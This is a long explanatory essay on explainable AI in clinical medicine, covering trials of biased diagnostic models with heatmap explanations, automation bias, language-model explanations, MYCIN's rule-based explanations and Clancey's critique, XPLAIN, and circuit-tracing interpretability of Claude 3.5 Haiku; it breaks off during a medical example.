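Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were standard. The three biases, each tested with and without heatmaps, made six groups. Nobody told the clinicians which predictions were biased. The researchers expected the biased scores to lower accuracy and the heatmaps to partly offset the loss.

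The researchers also tried to make the fault easy to see. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the "pneumonia" model had really learned to estimate age. Bone density changes with age, so on one X-ray the model's heatmap marked the collar bones, chest bones and spine, but not the lungs.

### Accuracy with and without heatmaps

Accuracy here is the share of judgements that were correct, and clinicians made three judgements per vignette. The table combines the changes that Jabbour and colleagues reported with the percentages in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The 95% intervals give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

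| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore left it unclear whether heatmaps helped, and a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered almost two-thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. Even with heatmaps, clinicians were clearly less accurate than they had been with no model.

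The averages understate the effect of the bias, because the model's score was biased for only one of the three diagnoses. If the whole loss occurred on that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points (3 × 11.3). The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that the loss was mainly in *specificity*, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. By this account, the clinicians' added errors came mostly from accepting the model's diagnosis of a disease that the patient did not have.

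Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the finding that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". That goes slightly beyond the registered outcomes, which were the accuracy of diagnoses and treatment choices, because a clinician could have noticed the bright bones and still let a pneumonia score of 90 influence her.

### Possible reasons

Heatmaps may be a poor way to reveal this kind of fault. To interpret the bright bones, a clinician has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is using age in place of signs of pneumonia. She might even approve, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Heatmaps suit the COPD model even less, because a filter over the whole X-ray has no particular location to mark. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers thought written descriptions might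 work better.

Many clinicians may also not have been looking for bias. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics. A doctor who did not know this could easily dismiss an odd heatmap as a quirk of the software.

A third suggestion is that convincing heatmaps increase trust in the model. If this were the main effect, heatmaps should have made the biased model more harmful, but accuracy was slightly higher with them. The confidence interval is compatible with heatmaps lowering accuracy by about 2.7 points at most. Trust in heatmaps also cannot explain the 11.3-point loss among clinicians who saw none. It could still have cancelled out a benefit if the heatmaps warned some clinicians and reassured others.

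The loss looks like *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, these figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

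The data from Jabbour and colleagues cannot show how much of the failure was due to the heatmaps and how much to clinicians' ignorance of bias. A new trial could randomly give some clinicians a short lesson on bias, and ask everyone what they thought the model was responding to. It could also give some of them fake explanations. If these influence clinicians as much as real ones, the clinicians are not responding to the content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used such a test for a model that suggests insulin doses. In ten cases, the features and their contributions were shuffled to make the explanations wrong, and the clinicians were not told.

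A single clinician would also struggle to discover a bias, because a bias is a pattern across patients. A high pneumonia score for one 85-year-old may be correct. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (2025) recommends looking for systematic bias in explanations of the model's overall behaviour, combined with measures of how it treats different groups. To detect the bias in the age-biased model, a hospital would only have to compare false alarms among patients over and under 80, which it could do before any doctor used the model.

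### From a survey to a ward

The clinicians in the survey could not examine a patient, order another scan or wait to see whether a drug worked. Their mistakes could not harm anyone, which may have made them less careful. On a ward, they would have more information but less time. Rohan Khera and colleagues argued in an editorial, quoted by AuntMinnie, that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse. But staff who used the model for months might learn that it gave nearly every old patient a high pneumonia score. The survey cannot show which of these effects would be larger.

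Biased scores were also unusually common in the trial, appearing in half of the vignettes that had a model. If only one patient in ten got a biased score and the effects were otherwise the same, heatmaps would raise average accuracy by about 3 points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1). The tool would look useful to the hospital, even though the patients harmed by the bias might all be over 80.

Clinicians at work may also pay less attention to a model than survey participants do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their ordinary work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

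### How much explanations add to a prediction

Ud Din and colleagues found that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement, but this count overstates the evidence for explanations because it includes gains that came from the model's predictions. In one of their examples, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. Almost all of the gain came from the predictions, and the additional 0.8 points with heatmaps were not statistically significant.

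*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, reports less favourable results. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI. Effects on trust were just as mixed, although less trust can be a good result. In two studies, trust or understanding fell when the system explained incorrect advice.

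Neither count measures how large the effects are, and many of the studies are small. The studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The 2.8-point difference was statistically significant but small. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

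Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes, and only two reported a benefit. Both used systems designed to stop clinicians from agreeing too easily, for example by presenting contrasting explanations. In another study, researchers chose cases that the model got wrong, and clinicians followed the model in 86% of them.

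### Explanations in words

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which might avoid some of the problems with heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no AI help. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

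Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw the list of five were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without help, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, 30.4% of answers matched the model's in the step-by-step group, 30.6% in the plain-diagnosis group and 80% in the list group. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by getting radiologists to accept correct advice.

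Part of the gain may also have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where help made the most difference. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

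Explanations can affect experts and lay people differently. In a *Nature Medicine* study published by Xu and colleagues in August 2026, lay people judged whether moles were cancerous and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone. Physicians improved by 25.8% with the answer alone and by 17.7% with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

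HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. Asking them to commit to a diagnosis before they see the explanation might therefore reduce overreliance.

An explanation of a wrong answer can help, because it may contain the evidence against that answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), a study of people reading radiology reports, found tasks on which both the readers and the AI were wrong at first. When the readers saw the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction, their judgement shifted to the correct one. Jabbour and colleagues had hoped their heatmaps would have this kind of effect.

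### Causability

In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) proposed judging explanations by their effect on the user. They define *causability* as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert "a specified level of causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular context of use. They modelled it on usability, which measures how well people can use a product. They use *explainability* to mean only highlighting the parts of the input or model that contributed to an output. A heatmap can therefore provide explainability while giving the expert hardly any causal understanding.

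Holzinger and colleagues take their example of a human explanation from a pathologist who had diagnosed an inflamed fatty liver, probably due to alcohol. Asked what was relevant on the slides, he listed about a dozen observations, including fat in roughly 30% of the tissue and swollen liver cells surrounded by white blood cells. A colleague can use this list because she has also learned how alcohol damages a liver. Most machine learning models contain no such causal model, so someone has to connect their explanations to the doctor's causal model. Holzinger and colleagues also admit that human experts cannot always explain their own decisions.

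One proposed way to measure causability is to ask whether an explanation has enough detail, how much time and effort it takes, and how satisfied the user is, separately for questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. None of these measures tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model, so a fluent but false explanation could score well on all of them.

The definition also leaves open what the user should understand. With the biased pneumonia model, this could be why the patient cannot breathe or why the score is high. A question such as "What score would the model give if this patient were 60?" would test whether clinicians understood the score. Jabbour and colleagues could have marked the answers, because they built the bias themselves, and used them to separate clinicians who did not understand the heatmap from those who understood it and followed the score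 anyway.

### Satisfaction, understanding or better decisions

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to the other two. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the groups of radiologists found the AI about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose understanding of explanations often differed from what they thought they had understood. Xu and colleagues found that people often considered vague or generic reasons more convincing.

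Understanding is the right test of an explanation for people who have to find or repair a fault, such as developers and hospital safety teams. A doctor treating a patient mainly needs to make a better decision, so explanations for doctors should be judged by whether they improve decisions. Average accuracy alone can't show that they do. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so even a false explanation would tend to raise their scores if it made them agree with the model more often. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, as Jabbour and colleagues did by separating standard from biased predictions.

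A doctor may not need an explanation to make a better decision. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need to know how far they can rely on a recommendation. For the age-biased model, this could be a note beside the score that the model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80. The note would help the doctor more than an image with the bones highlighted, but someone would first have to test the model on patients over 80.

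## MYCIN: a program that could retrace every step but not justify its rules

In the 1970s, users of a program called MYCIN could type a question and read the answer in English, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial had to work out from a picture of bright bones what a model was responding to. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to recommend antibiotics for patients with serious infections, such as meningitis. It was not a learned model, because the researchers wrote its rules, eventually about 500, by hand with the help of specialists. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that MYCIN was running in a research setting and would need further evaluation before routine use in clinics.

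Because people could read every rule, MYCIN shows how much retracing can explain when complexity doesn't get in the way.

### A consultation

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a consultation about bacteria from a patient's blood. After 14 questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY instead of answering.

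MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying to apply, rule 37. In plainer words, the rule is:

If the organism

- is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test for bacteria),
- has the shape of a rod,
- can grow with or without oxygen, and
- did not infect the patient in hospital,

then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

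The printout separates the first three conditions, which MYCIN has already established, from the fourth, which depends on the user's answer. The user types WHY again to find out why the category matters. MYCIN prints rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. The rule finds members of the category with the same oxygen requirements as the patient's organism and gives strong evidence (0.9) for each match.

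The user can also ask where a conclusion came from. The conditions in the printout are numbered, so the user types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN reached its conclusion about oxygen. MYCIN replies that rule 27 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and 0.2 that it grows only without oxygen. For HOW 1.1, about the dye test, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user answered.

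These answers are faithful because they come from the rules that MYCIN runs. The researchers built each rule from a library of 60 components and gave every component a template for turning it into English. When they added a rule made of the same components, MYCIN could explain it without anyone writing new text for it.

### The record behind the answers

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks for rules that draw conclusions about identity. If a rule has a condition that MYCIN hasn't settled yet, settling it becomes a new goal, for which MYCIN tries other rules or asks the user. It records all this in a *history tree*. The part behind the consultation above looks like this:

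- Goal: identity of the organism (rule 3)
  - Goal: category of the organism (rule 37)
    - Goal: whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital (question 15)

WHY moves up the tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that produced it. The tree also records which rules failed and why, so MYCIN can explain why it did *not* reach a conclusion. In one example, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN's answer is that only rule 33 could have suggested streptococcus, and that rule requires a round organism, but the patient's is a rod.

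### What a certainty of 0.8 means

The numbers in the rules are *certainty factors*. They run from −1, for something known to be false, to +1, for something known to be true. When MYCIN applies a rule, it takes the certainty of the least certain condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. Suppose the conditions of rule 37 are all certain except the one about oxygen, which has a certainty of 0.8. The evidence for Enterobacteriaceae is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, MYCIN combines them as

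X + Y(1 − X).

In one consultation, the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* rose from 0.55 to 0.74 when rule 3 applied. Rule 3 must have contributed a certainty of about 0.42, because 0.55 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.74.

A user could follow this arithmetic without knowing whether it was sensible, and some of it was initially flawed. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on MYCIN's certainty factors, describes how the program originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. This was below MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2, so one rule could outweigh all the others, and this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. Around 1977 the researchers replaced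 the subtraction with a formula that gives about 0.99 in the same case.

It was also unclear what the factors meant. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the conditions raised the probability of the conclusion by 20%, or that the person who wrote the rule was only 20% sure of any connection. Many factors also reflected the danger of missing a diagnosis. The rule for burn patients, for example, gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who reads the factor as a probability will therefore overestimate how common *Pseudomonas* is in these patients. Retracing MYCIN's steps shows how it used the number, but not which of these considerations went into it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

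### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he was soon puzzled by one of MYCIN's simplest rules, which forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. He knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sets the age limit at 8 and gives the missing reasons:

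1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's developing bones.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change, so doctors should not give the drug.

MYCIN could display the rule but none of these reasons, because nobody had put them into the program. It didn't need them to avoid prescribing tetracycline to a six-year-old. Randall Davis, who developed the WHY command, had pointed out that it could explain only why MYCIN requested a piece of information, so a doctor who wanted to know why a rule was true had to look elsewhere.

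The reasons matter most when a doctor is thinking of breaking the rule. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline could stop it, stained teeth may be an acceptable side effect. A doctor who knows only the rule can't make this comparison.

A doctor who understands how infections spread can also handle cases that no rule covers. Clancey describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it did not normally occur. People usually caught the fungus by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds carried it to the Bay Area. The rule about travel did not fit these patients, even though they were infected by the usual mechanism.

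### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey discovered how much knowledge MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to use them to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, using one rule as an example. The rule applies to patients with bacterial meningitis when there is only circumstantial evidence about which bacteria are responsible. If such a patient is taking steroids, the rule suggests *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

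*Support* is the justification of the rule. Steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

*Structure* is how the rule's concepts fit into larger groups. Steroid use is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis. MYCIN's rules do not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

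*Strategy* is the plan for what to consider first. A doctor might ask about steroids early because they widen the range of possible causes. MYCIN may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone entered the alcoholism rule first.

The alcoholism rule shows how a faithful printout can mislead readers. Two of its conditions are that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism is medical evidence. The age condition is there just to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Because the printout presents both conditions in the same way, a student could easily conclude that being over 17 makes certain bacteria more likely.

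### Kinds of justification

Not every rule needs a causal justification. Some of MYCIN's rules identify an organism by its properties, and others follow from a definition or from common knowledge. One such rule is that a male patient is not pregnant, and simply pointing out that this is common knowledge is explanation enough. Rules about causes need more. Clancey divides them by how much is known, following Szolovits and Pauker:

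- *Empirical association*: two things go together, but nobody understands the process.
- *Complication*: doctors know which thing causes the other, but not the conditions under which it does so.
- *Mechanism*: researchers have a good model of the process.

Most of MYCIN's causal rules were about complications, so even a perfect record of the specialists' knowledge would often have stopped short of a mechanism. (Doctors also accept some treatments without knowing how they work, as a later section describes.)

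Clancey reports that physicians, too, "very often can't explain why the rules are correct", even when they believe and follow them. When they did give reasons, they were so slow and tentative that he doubted they had used those reasons to make the decision. He thought doctors skip the intermediate steps because the steps stay the same from patient to patient. This weakens the complaint that MYCIN was less able than a human expert to justify its rules. But a doctor who can't remember why children shouldn't take tetracycline can look it up or ask a colleague, and can then decide whether the reason applies to a particular child.

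### How much detail is enough

A causal explanation can always go deeper. Someone who asks how tetracycline binds to bone will soon need the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observes that most people are satisfied much earlier, when the explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable.

For this reason, he often explained rules by making them more general. Under one rule, a low white blood cell count suggests that *E. coli* or two similar bacteria may be causing an infection. A low count means that the immune system is weak, so bacteria already living in the body can cause disease. This explanation leaves out the molecular details but connects the rule to the familiar idea that infection is a war between the body and its invaders.

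Clancey also wrote a program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as parts of such a story, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site of infection, multiply and cause symptoms. To explain the link between alcoholism and pneumococcal meningitis, the program printed that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, and that their defences are weaker. The reader still had to know that pneumococci live in the throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

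A familiar explanation can still be false. For years, medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the rule about low sugar remains useful. A student who judged the explanation by whether it was satisfying and led to correct diagnoses would have had no reason to doubt it.

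Clancey thought MYCIN would often do badly if it reasoned through the causal steps to reach a diagnosis, because doctors can't observe many of those steps. For example, they may have to use the diagnosis itself to infer how bacteria entered the body. In his account, experts mostly go straight from evidence to likely causes, and use their knowledge of mechanisms to check a diagnosis or handle an unusual case. A good explanation of a diagnosis may therefore include steps that played no part in reaching it.

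### Causal rules for different readers

Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a prototype whose rules could themselves represent causal steps. In their example, overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The glands increase a chemical messenger called cyclic AMP, which stimulates the cells that break down bone. This releases calcium into the blood, more calcium reaches the urine, and stones form.

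The prototype shortens this chain to suit the user. Each concept has a complexity score, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The explanation includes the first and last steps, plus any concept whose complexity is between the user's rating and two points above it. A user rated 3 reads only that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes stones. A user rated 7 who asks about the bone also reads about cyclic AMP. Each concept also has an importance score, and a concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's rating appears regardless of its complexity.

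Wallis and Shortliffe also distinguish between rules that go from cause to effect and rules that go from effect to cause. When an unborn baby's red blood cells break down, a substance called bilirubin almost certainly builds up in the fluid around the baby. But a doctor who finds bilirubin there can't be nearly certain that the baby's cells are breaking down, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid. To work out the probability, she would need to know how common each possible cause is and how often it leads to bilirubin. A causal chain doesn't provide those figures, so Wallis and Shortliffe preferred to ask an expert for the strength of the rule from effect to cause.

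Somebody also has to decide where the causal chain stops. Beyond that point, the prototype prints a short text that a person has stored with the rule. Errors in this text don't change the program's conclusions, so correct diagnoses are no evidence that the text is right. Even the kidney stone chain omits that parathyroid hormone makes the kidneys retain calcium, which works against stone formation. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge this and call the chain highly simplified.

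### A program written from its reasons

William Swartout found the same problem in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is too high. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, the program answered that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that this answer omits the reason for the check, which is that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous.

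Other explanations from the program included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, that would confuse a doctor. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had known the reasons, but the program could work without them.

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. It started from two collections of knowledge, one of causal facts and one of general methods. The facts included that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way. One of the methods was to reduce the dose for patients with any finding that causes the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN applied this method to the facts and wrote one instruction for calcium and another for potassium.

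When a doctor asked why the new program wanted the potassium level, it could look up the method and facts that had produced the instruction. It then explained that low potassium and digitalis can both disturb the heartbeat, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. This is a domain-level causal account, and it is also faithful to the program, because XPLAIN used the same causal facts to write it. Training a neural network leaves no such record of reasons. (Retracing the computation inside a neural network is the subject of the next section.)

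Writing down the causes also exposed a mistake. The original program treated myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, as high calcium does. Myxedema did not fit XPLAIN's general method, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature. They found that with myxedema the kidneys instead remove digitalis more slowly, so the drug builds up. The program should have accounted for myxedema when calculating how quickly the drug leaves the body.

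XPLAIN rewrote large parts of the digitalis program but not all of it, and its causal facts justified less than its explanations might suggest. Those facts explain why a doctor should reduce the dose when calcium is high, but not by how much. The original program multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was above 10, whereas an example from XPLAIN multiplies it by 0.8 if calcium is above 11. The causal facts are consistent with both rules, so choosing between them would require evidence about what happens to patients on each dose.

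### What a justification is for

Clancey originally thought of support, the justification for a rule, as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In 1993 he instead called it a *design rationale*, a record of why people built a model as they did, which helps them improve it. The record should state what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. People can come up with any number of reasons for or against the same rule, depending on the circumstances, so having a reason does not prove the rule is right.

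The correction about myxedema fits this view well. Its rationale would be that the old program confused greater sensitivity to a drug with slower removal of it, which the next person to revise the program would need to know. The tetracycline rule also fits, because deciding how much stained teeth should count against a dangerous infection takes more than knowing the chemistry of bone.

But Clancey's new view does not make all justifications equally good. A laboratory can investigate whether tetracycline binds to children's growing bones. If it did not, the rule would lose its support, however useful the explanation had been to the people who wrote it.

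Clancey also regretted treating MYCIN as an expert whose knowledge students should absorb. In 1975 he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later thought he should have called it a representation of what three particular doctors knew. If he could start again, he would show students some cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to find patients in the clinic for whom it failed and to explain why.

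## A language model's arithmetic and diagnoses: retracing the computation inside a neural network

MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning in English because people had written its rules in words. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another, and nobody writes its rules. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for retracing part of such a network's computation in terms that people can read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The second paper's examples include an addition problem and a medical case.

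### Why a complete record explains so little

Retracing the full computation would take even longer for a large language model than for the mammogram model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. Someone who checked one multiplication per second, day and night, would need about 5,500 years to finish one token.

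Even a short extract of the computation would be hard to interpret, because a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things. Researchers suspect this happens because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three concepts. Concept A raises the first neuron, B raises the second, and C raises both equally. If both neurons are at 3, either C is present, or A and B are both present. We can't tell which from the neurons alone. If few concepts are usually present at once, C is the better guess, because it explains both values with one concept. Anthropic's method relies on the same assumption at a much larger scale.

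### How to build an attribution graph

Language models like Haiku contain two main kinds of layer. *Attention* layers move information from one token's position to another, and *MLP* layers process the information at each position.

The researchers first train a second network to imitate the MLP layers. In place of neurons it has *features*, 30 million of them for Haiku. (These are internal to the network, unlike the input features of a credit score.) Training reduces the sum

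(error in reproducing the MLP outputs)² + λ × (penalty for active features),

where λ sets the importance of the penalty. The penalty keeps nearly all the features switched off at any moment, so that on average only about 235 are active for each token. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example, and another might make the model more likely to output the name of a capital city.

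The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce but have no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information, and hold them fixed. With these additions, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt.

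With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. An earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection. In an invented example, a Texas feature gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Dallas feature, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from a feature for states, and 0.4 from an error node. Two-thirds of the total of 3 comes from the Dallas feature. The order in which the inputs are added doesn't matter, so there is no need to average over different orders, as Shapley values do.

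An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, with arrows leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the ones that matter least. The researchers then grouped features that play the same role, which they did by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. For example, when the model completed the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. They played the same role because all that mattered for the acronym was that the word starts with D.

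The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change features in the original model and observe the output. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed one path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and another that was direct. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

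The researchers usually suppress a feature by setting it to the negative of its original value or lower, rather than just switching it off. Features never take such values in normal use.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit:

- *Rough size*: features for adding something near 57 lead to features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. These lead to features for a sum near 92.
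- *Last digit*: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding such a pair. This leads to features for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the answer for this to work. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead. The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision, which helps narrow the range.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this intermediate step. A feature that reads two numbers a and b directly can only add up separate contributions from them, u(a) + v(b), and it is active if the total is above some threshold. For simplicity, let the threshold be zero. Suppose such a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, because both sums are 5. Then

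[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] > 0.

The same four terms can be rearranged as

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0,

so at least one of these brackets must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those is 5. No feature can recognise a sum in one step.

Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Features suppressed | What happened |
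|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The last-digit path weakened but the size path mostly stayed intact; the model output 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The model output 91 |
| Rough size of the two numbers | The size path weakened but the last-digit path did not |
| Adding a 6 and a 9 | The likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | The likely answers spread over a wider range |

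The answer 98 is what one would expect if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. Adding 39 and 59 by the method taught in school would also give 98. The better evidence for separate paths is that weakening either one left the other mostly intact, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on what is carried over from the ones.

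A more surprising test used a list of academic references with no addition sign in it. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead, which has the last digit the labels implied, since 9 + 9 = 18.

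Labels for arithmetic features are unusually easy to check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. They had made mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone, such as labelling the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as one that recognises a sum ending in 5. Labels for medical concepts can't be checked in the same way, because there is no complete list of cases to test.

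### Choosing a question for a pregnant patient

In the medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Haiku had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine.

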